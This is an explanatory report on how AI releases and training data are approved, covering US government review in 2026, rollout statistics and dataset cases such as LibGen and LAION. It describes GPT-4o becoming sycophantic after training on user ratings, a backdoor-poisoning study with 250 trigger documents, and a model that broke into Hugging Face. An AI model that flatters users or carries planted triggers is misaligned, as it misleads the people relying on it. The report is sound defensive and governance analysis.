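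Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality, which few compliance departments had planned for. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

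The grounds for the order were unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the order had apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, with no formal testing or agreed threshold. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless".

The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that this theory was a poor fit, because a model's future answers don't exist yet and the department has said that potential access does not count as a release. The department could have tried to list the models as controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

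On June 16, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company permission for a broad launch.

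A CNBC report from mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said the government was now choosing which companies got early access. A White House official told CNBC that it doesn't approve private companies' releases.

The administration finished its framework around the start of August but didn't publish it. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026), the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. US models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, even though a weight release can't be undone.

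### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Adam Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know exactly which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for testing because OpenAI gave Astra to the UK AI Security Institute before releasing it.

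Conner set out the evidence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). No single measure created a licence, but a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. Executives seem to agree, as some told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

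On paper, the administration has the stronger argument. The order is voluntary, and Section 3(c) rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a company has to go to court to get that protection, and its model may be unavailable while it waits for a ruling.

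In practice, the government held a release gate for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for its agreement before the broad launch. But it was a poor gate, because the review threshold is classified, the public doesn't know the criterion for passing, and no published record explains why GPT-5.6 could launch widely on July 8 but not on June 26. The government's authority to refuse is also in doubt. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances. So the engineers who have to fix a model may not be allowed to know what standard it failed.

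### Arguments for and against mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review argue that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a danger it profits from creating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model if third-party tests find unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A government reviewer would be more independent than anyone on a company's payroll, and could use classified knowledge of likely targets. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the order's benchmark as the foundation that a workable mandatory system would need, even though the order rejects such a system.

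Opponents of compulsory review think voluntary testing can achieve the same with less danger. The James Madison Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine models before release since 2024. Companies could share models with important new capabilities a few weeks early, which would give officials time to prepare without a new law. The institute argues that a compulsory release gate would eventually become a political tool for whoever inherited it. Conner, who favours legislation, similarly fears that a president could secretly give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold up a company while its rival launches.

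RANE warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Delays have been short so far, with OpenAI waiting 12 days for approval. A month's delay would matter more to a company racing a rival than to most of its customers. But a short average delay doesn't much help a company that can't predict whether its own review will take a week or never end, so published deadlines might reduce the burden more than lighter tests would.

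Weight releases also raise a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless.

Voluntary review works only if the company agrees to wait, so it offers no protection against a developer that disagrees with the testers or is desperate to launch first. Such a developer is probably more likely than most to release something dangerous. This gap is the strongest reason for a power to block releases. The events of June support opponents' fear that such a power could be used arbitrarily, but they happened because an official stretched an export law, so they are weaker evidence of how a law written for this purpose would work.

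Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided the government discloses the restriction, courts can review it and Congress might override it. Such a law would work best with a public standard and a deadline for each review. It would also have to cover internal use, because a government that examines only finished products would have missed the model that broke into Hugging Face.

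## Customer impact and staged rollout

A new model can pass every safety test and still harm customers, because they have built products and routines around the old version and are sometimes attached to it. A customer impact assessment is a written account of these effects, which the approver reads alongside the test results. It should state whom the change affects, what they rely on now, what will be different, which groups face more risk, how much notice they need and how they can return to the old version.

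### Assessing the impact

The template Microsoft (2022) published for its own teams is a good starting point for the first four questions. A team first describes an intended use by stating who will use the system, for what and where. It then lists the stakeholders for that use, with the benefits and harms for each. The template's later questions cover predictable failures, deliberate misuse, and uses the team never designed or tested for.

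A companion guide from Microsoft (2022) uses the example of a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The team in the example lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, because the predictions may be less accurate for emergencies and the staff more stressed. The guide also warns that people on low incomes may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons. A model trained on their records could predict short stays for poor patients with severe health needs, and an average accuracy score would hide both this error and any loss of accuracy for emergency patients.

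Microsoft teams must report a system to the company's Office of Responsible AI if its use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. They update the system's impact assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. But the sign-off is weak, because reviewers confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work", not that they accept the harms it describes.

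Microsoft has since rebuilt the internal standard behind the template. Staff now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software gives them the requirements that fit its risks, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and over 450 reviews of sensitive uses. These figures don't measure how often a review changed a release. A new policy on open-ended conversation requires teams to limit emotional entanglement, with stronger protections for young people.

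ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives similar guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, explains that organisations should set thresholds for sensitive uses, decide who signs off and specify when they need outside validation. The standard's final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), recommends considering a new assessment when the users, data, performance or contracts change, and completing it before making the change. Another trigger is a "change in customer expectations", which is easy to miss because people can start relying on an unchanged model for something new, such as advice during a breakdown.

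Microsoft's template has a space for a planned retirement date, but none for notice or a way to return to the previous model. Here is how the invented company might cover all six questions when it replaces its March model with one that gives shorter answers in a plainer tone.

| Who | What they rely on | What could go wrong | Notice and way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that sorts complaints with the model | A fixed answer format, and its own tests of the March model | Its software misreads the new format, and its tests no longer apply | Six months' notice, with the old version available throughout |
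| The bank's customers, who never use the model directly | A person reading urgent complaints | The new model marks an urgent complaint as routine | The bank's staff check a sample by hand during the switch |
| People in crisis | A familiar tone and reliable directions to help | Short answers seem cold, or omit the helpline | A message in the app beforehand. The company keeps the old model ready for everyone |
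| Teenagers | Protections tuned to the March model | The protections miss the new model's phrasing | No launch until testers have repeated the age-related tests |

Letting customers choose between the old and new versions works for the bank, whose engineers can compare them. It works less well for people in crisis, who may prefer the version that is worse for them. The company should choose for those users and be ready to reverse the decision for everyone.

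### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, and in the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

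The cause lay in training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also included changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

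Before the launch, the company had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like it.
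- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

Testers had raised what OpenAI called "subjective flags" about an update with good scores, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

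The A/B result deserved less weight than it got. The test measured preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Their assessment was the only evidence that pointed to the fault, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B result, which the fault had probably improved.

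In OpenAI's defence, the testers' warning was vague, and experienced testers may often feel that something is slightly off. OpenAI did not say how many earlier updates had drawn similar comments and turned out fine. If most had, a rule that any unease stops a launch would have blocked many good updates. Under a better rule, the approver could have delayed the launch for a few days while the testers described what bothered them and someone wrote a test for it.

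By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI hadn't told them about the update in advance because it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

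OpenAI then promised to change its launch criteria. It would formally treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and list the known limitations of incremental updates in their announcements.

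OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses the mistake directly. But OpenAI didn't say how strong the testers' objection must be or who could insist on it, so someone who wants to launch can still argue that an objection is too vague. The new sycophancy tests could also miss the problem if they produce a single average, because sycophancy can vary by topic. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a 2026 study in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

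### Retirement and notice

Withdrawing a model can harm customers as much as launching one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had organised their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and described losing it as a bereavement. The next day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back and acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much its qualities mattered. It returned to their menus within a week, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Companies that used the model through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, kept access throughout.

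Just over three months earlier, OpenAI had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. The protests showed that people were attached to the model, but not whether it was good for them. They might have been attached because it helped them or because it always agreed with them. Sudden withdrawal hurts people in both cases, so even a model that encourages dependence should be retired on a planned schedule.

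The second time, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice, announcing on January 29, 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be half a million people if ChatGPT had 500 million users. These users had kept choosing GPT-4o when newer models were available, so they probably included many of those who depended on it most. An impact assessment would have to consider how strongly people relied on the model as well as how many did.

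Business customers need longer, because they have to test the replacement in their own software. Developers help them with version pinning, which lets a customer's software request one dated version of a model. Software that requests only the general name may get a new version whenever the developer redirects that name. Pinning keeps a customer's test results relevant, but the developer can still change the classifiers and other safeguards around a pinned model. Pinning ends when the developer retires the version.

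The notice period therefore determines how much protection a business gets. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation committed the company to giving API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That should be enough for a small software company, but not for a bank whose approval process takes four months. A developer could set the period by asking its slowest regulated customers how long they need, and start counting only when the replacement is available for testing. No notice period covers every case. Anthropic's customers, for example, lost two models at once under the government order of June 2026. A business that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second model it has already tested.

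### What a small rollout can reveal

The smaller the first group in a staged rollout, the more likely the developer is to miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the chance that it never appears in 10,000 conversations is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose the invented company handles 200,000 conversations a day and, as in the first example, gives the new model to 5% of customers for two weeks. If those customers are typical, they have about 10,000 conversations a day.

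| Stage | Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day at 5% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| Three days at 5% | 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| Fourteen days at 5% | 140,000 | 14 | Under one in a million |
| Five days at 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost zero |

A developer that widens access after a quiet first day could easily miss the fault. After two weeks, the fault has almost certainly occurred, but the developer may not know. If users report one case in 20, the 14 expected cases produce an average of 0.7 reports, and the developer has a 50% chance of receiving none. The developer needs to search a sample of conversations for faults, within its privacy rules, as well as wait for complaints.

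A staged rollout also needs a comparison group. Suppose the old model has a fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the new one has it in 2. If each model handles 10,000 conversations on the first day, the old one will produce about one case and the new one about two, which could easily be chance. A million conversations with each would produce about 100 and 200 cases, a difference too large to be chance.

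These calculations assume that faults are spread evenly, but many aren't. If a fault breaks only one bank's software, a random 5% of customers has a 95% chance of leaving out that bank, however many conversations the sample includes. Or a fault might occur in 1% of conversations in a language that accounts for one conversation in a thousand. The fortnight's trial would include about 140 conversations in that language, with about a 24% chance that none of them showed the fault. The company should deliberately include some customers from each high-risk group in its impact assessment, once its tests give it reason to think those customers will be safe.

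Some harms wouldn't appear even in a large sample. Emotional dependence can take months to develop, so a two-week trial will mostly miss it. In its first account of the GPT-4o problem, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People rarely report an answer they enjoyed, and the bank's customers in the table above can't report a model they don't know about. Attackers may not be in the trial, or may save a jailbreak until the model is available to everyone. Other harms arise only at scale, as when thousands of companies rely on one model and all make the same mistake on the same day.

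A rollout also reveals faults by exposing customers to them. That is reasonable for minor faults, such as badly formatted dates, but not for severe ones, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. For severe harms, evidence of safety is needed before the first stage. The rollout then checks that evidence and limits the damage if it was wrong.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In a staged rollout, everyone is expected to get the model soon. An approver can also decide that a model is safe enough for selected users but not for the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected attackers to value this ability as much as defenders would. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large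 increase in capabilities". Anthropic made the decision on its own judgment, stating that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction.

The first users were the partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme to secure important software. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners would do defensive work, looking for and fixing weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and would share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.) Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

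On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

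One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public model, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers to detect dangerous requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When they detected one, they blocked Fable's answer and in most cases passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had tested the classifiers extensively against jailbreaks. According to AINews, the weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes after harmless requests, and Anthropic kept traffic records for 30 days. Existing Mythos Preview users could move to a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, as ITPro reported.

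The June 2 statement and the June 9 launch are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, although a company would normally know a week before a launch that its safeguards were nearly ready. More likely, the two announcements described different goals. On June 2, Anthropic wanted safeguards precise enough to let the public use the model's hacking skills for defence. Fable 5 didn't need that precision because it gave most people a weaker model for risky subjects. Either way, Anthropic hadn't published a measurable standard for the safeguards, so outsiders couldn't check whether Fable 5 had met Anthropic's standard or whether the company had lowered it.

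Restricted access gave defenders only a short head start, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Most defenders also had to wait. About 200 organisations had access or would soon get it, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. In October, Anthropic opened a larger verification programme, similar to OpenAI's vetting for GPT-6 Astra, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

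The approver also learns less about misuse from a restricted release than from a public one. A bank scanning its own code has little reason to try to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, so a trial with such partners that turns up no misuse is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold in public use. Anthropic recognised in April that it needed another source of evidence, and planned to try its new safeguards first on an Opus model that would be less dangerous if they failed.

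## Approving major dataset changes

A company can restrict a model to a few customers or roll back to an older one, but it can't remove a single document's influence from a trained model, because training mixes the influence of every document into the same weights. Engineers who discover a bad source afterwards can train a new model without it, which may cost as much as the original run, or train the existing model further to suppress what it learned. Suppression is cheaper but easier to reverse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo existing methods of making models resist tampering.

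Faults in data are also hard to trace. A tester who notices a strange answer can rarely tell which of several hundred million documents caused it, and someone who plants a fault will try to keep it hidden during tests. Before training, a company can remove a source simply by deleting files. It therefore needs a separate gate for data, even if it reviews every finished model.

### What counts as a major change

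Nobody can review every new web page, but a company should treat five kinds of change as major:

- **A new source.** It may bring knowledge, errors or legal claims that no earlier review considered.
- **A new licence basis for an existing source.** If a licence expires, or a team replaces bought books with downloaded copies, the text may be identical but the legal risk is not.
- **New personal or user data.** Customers who typed something into a chat window may not expect a model to learn from it, and models sometimes repeat what they have memorised.
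- **A changed filter.** A looser filter admits documents that nobody approved, although the list of sources looks the same.
- **New feedback or reward data.** A small amount can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as OpenAI found when a signal based on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

A newer copy of an approved source, such as this month's crawl of the same websites, normally needs only automated checks. As with model updates, the reviewer should compare it with the last copy someone approved, not just with last month's.

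### An approval record

The invented company wants to train its next model on an archive of two million laboratory protocols. Its approval record might look like this.

| Entry | What the company found and decided |
|---|---|
| Origin and rights | A scientific publisher offers a training licence for 1.6 million protocols. The other 400,000 are anonymous uploads with unclear terms, so the lawyers exclude them. |
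| Privacy | About 3,000 protocols contain details of patients. Engineers drop these and strip researchers' contact details from the rest. |
| Illegal content | Engineers compare the images with child-protection groups' lists of known abuse material and find no matches. |
| Hazardous knowledge | A keyword filter flags 140,000 protocols. A classifier and two biologists narrow these to 70,000 about dangerous pathogens, which stay out. |
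| Test contamination | About 1,100 protocols also appear in the company's own biology tests. Engineers remove them. |
| Poisoning risk | Excluding anonymous uploads closes the easiest route for an attacker. Engineers store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each remaining file, so that they can detect later edits. |
| Small trial run | Engineers train two small models that differ only in the archive. The one with the archive scores six points higher on biology and refuses dangerous requests equally often. |
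| Owner | The head of training data, who can't approve the change alone. The safety lead and a lawyer also sign. |
| Deletion plan | Every file carries a source label, and a register lists each model trained on the archive. If the licence ends, the files go within 30 days and no new model uses them. |

Contamination should have its own entry because it can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is in a later safety decision. In one of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, the model had to find errors in published lab protocols. A model trained on the correct versions would do better on such a test without necessarily being more useful in a laboratory. If the training data contained the dangerous requests from a refusal test, along with model refusals, the model might learn to refuse those exact requests but few others.

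Under the deletion plan, the company can stop using the archive, but models already trained on it will retain information from it until the company retires them. The lawyers should tell the publisher this before signing, because a publisher that expects complete removal may later sue for it.

A small trial run can also miss effects that appear only in larger models. It is mainly useful for catching surprises with little compute and showing testers where to look. Here, testers should examine biology closely in the full review because of the six-point gain.

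### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

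The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Larger models got proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with a normal passage, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

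The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed it.

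An approver should therefore pay more attention to how many documents an attacker could have added than to their share of the dataset. Suppose an attacker added 250 poisoned protocols to the 1.5 million that the invented company kept, or one in 6,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to read about 18,000 for a 95% chance. If the same 250 were in a training set of 500 million documents, the reviewer would have to read about six million. Random reading is a poor defence, so it matters more who could write to the source and whether the company can detect edits.

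The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can corrupt a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an ordinary quality filter would probably catch documents full of it. The largest model was also small by current standards. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Standard tests can still miss a backdoor, since a tester is unlikely to type the trigger by chance. Passing the tests at the release gate is therefore weak evidence that the training data wasn't poisoned.

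### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Companies can also change a model by removing material from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be hard to train on that subject later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without.

Their filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched each document for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepted those with fewer than two such words, over 90% of the total. A small classifier then checked the rest and excluded those that looked dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

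The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best safeguards that engineers add after training. This resistance is especially valuable for a weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it but can't easily recreate the missing data. Earlier researchers had spent over $200,000 building the collection of about 24,000 relevant papers and its companion tests.

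An approver should record the limits of filtering. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well, so a model with web access could look up much of what filtering had kept it from learning. No defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. They also measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless stand-in topics, which is very different from testing whether a model can help with a weapon.

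A filter that works for facts may not work for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. One possible explanation is that a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien's team also added false biology documents to confuse the filtered models, but to their surprise, the models often did better on the dangerous topics. Because the effects of data are hard to predict, a tighter filter also needs a trial run.

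### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and reading that text may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes developed the same obsession, although the data never mentioned cats.

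A follow-up paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. If this is right, the danger depends on a company's training method as well as its data. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The follow-up therefore had to concentrate on models with public weights, so the cause in OpenAI's models remains uncertain.

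Until researchers settle this, a record for model-written data should state which model wrote the data and what instructions it had. The trial run should also use the same training method as the real one, since a different method could hide the effect or create one that wouldn't occur in the real run.

### How Meta approved LibGen

The most detailed public account of a company approving a dataset comes from the lawsuit Kadrey v. Meta. Authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates accuse Meta of infringing their copyright by training its Llama models on their books. Some of the books came from LibGen, an online library of unauthorised copies.

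According to a court filing described in TechTwisted's *Zuckerberg Personally Approved Using Pirated Books for Meta AI Training, Lawsuit Claims*, Meta employees feared that using LibGen could damage the company's position with regulators. The AI team received approval after "escalation to MZ" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). This is the plaintiffs' account of Meta's internal messages, but a January order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) quotes one employee's warning. If the media reported the use of "a dataset we know to be pirated", the employee wrote, it "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". Meta had asked to keep such material sealed, and the judge concluded that it wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business secrets.

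The legal news service Law360 reported from other unsealed messages that staff also repeatedly discussed the downloads with lawyers. One engineer wrote that downloading "from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right".

If the authors' account is accurate, Meta's process had much of what a gate needs, since employees recognised the problem, lawyers knew about it, and the decision went to someone with clear authority. Meta still approved data that its own staff called pirated. The employee's quoted warning was about how regulators would react if the press found out, not whether Meta had a right to the books. A record with a separate entry for rights would have forced someone to answer that question in writing. Lawyers may dislike this because the other side in a lawsuit could obtain the answer.

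In June 2025, the court accepted Meta's defence that the training itself was fair use, a doctrine in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* explains that Meta also won on claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, while other copyright claims went ahead. The victory was narrow, because the judge thought the authors had offered too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. The court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* begins by remarking that AI companies "have been unable to resist the temptation" to use copyrighted material. The case was still running a year later, when Meta (2026) opposed an interlocutory appeal, which is one made before the trial court has finished.

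### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic also downloaded books from LibGen, which cost it much more. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 and overruled all 53 objections, as Pawlak reported in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement case and says several people have since appealed.

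AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* reports that the settlement covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. If a legal copy of each had cost $30, Anthropic could have bought them all for about $15 million, 1% of what it agreed to pay. It would also have needed to scan them, and some may have been out of print, but the comparison suggests that a data gate can save more money than it costs.

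The two cases don't give approvers a simple rule. Meta won on fair use even though it used LibGen, while Anthropic paid a record sum for downloading and keeping pirated books. A company can win on fair use for training and still owe money for how it obtained the data, so the record should cover acquisition and use separately.

### Publishing and recalling a dataset

A published dataset is as hard to recall as published weights. LAION, a German nonprofit, offered researchers LAION-5B, a dataset of captions and over 5.8 billion links to images on the public web. People used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the links before publishing them, but in December 2023 Stanford University researchers found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, 404 Media reported. Outside experts validated 1,008 of them.

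LAION withdrew the dataset and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. The cleaned version took eight months. LAION (2024) obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from British and Canadian child-protection groups, and more from the Stanford researcher. It compared these with hashes of its own images and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. This was about one link in 2.6 million, and many were probably dead already. LAION concluded that current filters alone weren't reliable enough and that anyone who builds a dataset from the web should also use such lists.

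LAION could do this only because it already had a hash for every image. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping in poisoned images. The company in the example above stores hashes for the same reason, and they would be just as useful in a recall.

LAION also had to help people clean their copies without giving them a list of illegal images, so it removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, most of them harmless. Anyone can compare the old and new versions and delete the links that were removed, but can't tell which few led to illegal images. Researchers who want the new dataset must also state their affiliation, which could make it easier to reach them if LAION finds another fault.

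Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that people had already trained on it. When the cleaned version appeared, Stanford researcher David Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One older version of Stable Diffusion had remained easily available until that week, when Runway ML took it down, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

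### What companies disclose about their data

Since August 2025, EU law has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content by the time the model goes on sale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what the summary must contain. A provider must list the large public datasets it used, describe the private ones, name its web crawlers and give the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also disclose whether it trained on data from users of any of its products. A provider that trains the model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a materially significant change.

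Large companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. Many were published as enforcement began on August 2. But AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a rights holder couldn't check which pages a model had learned from. On August 24, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

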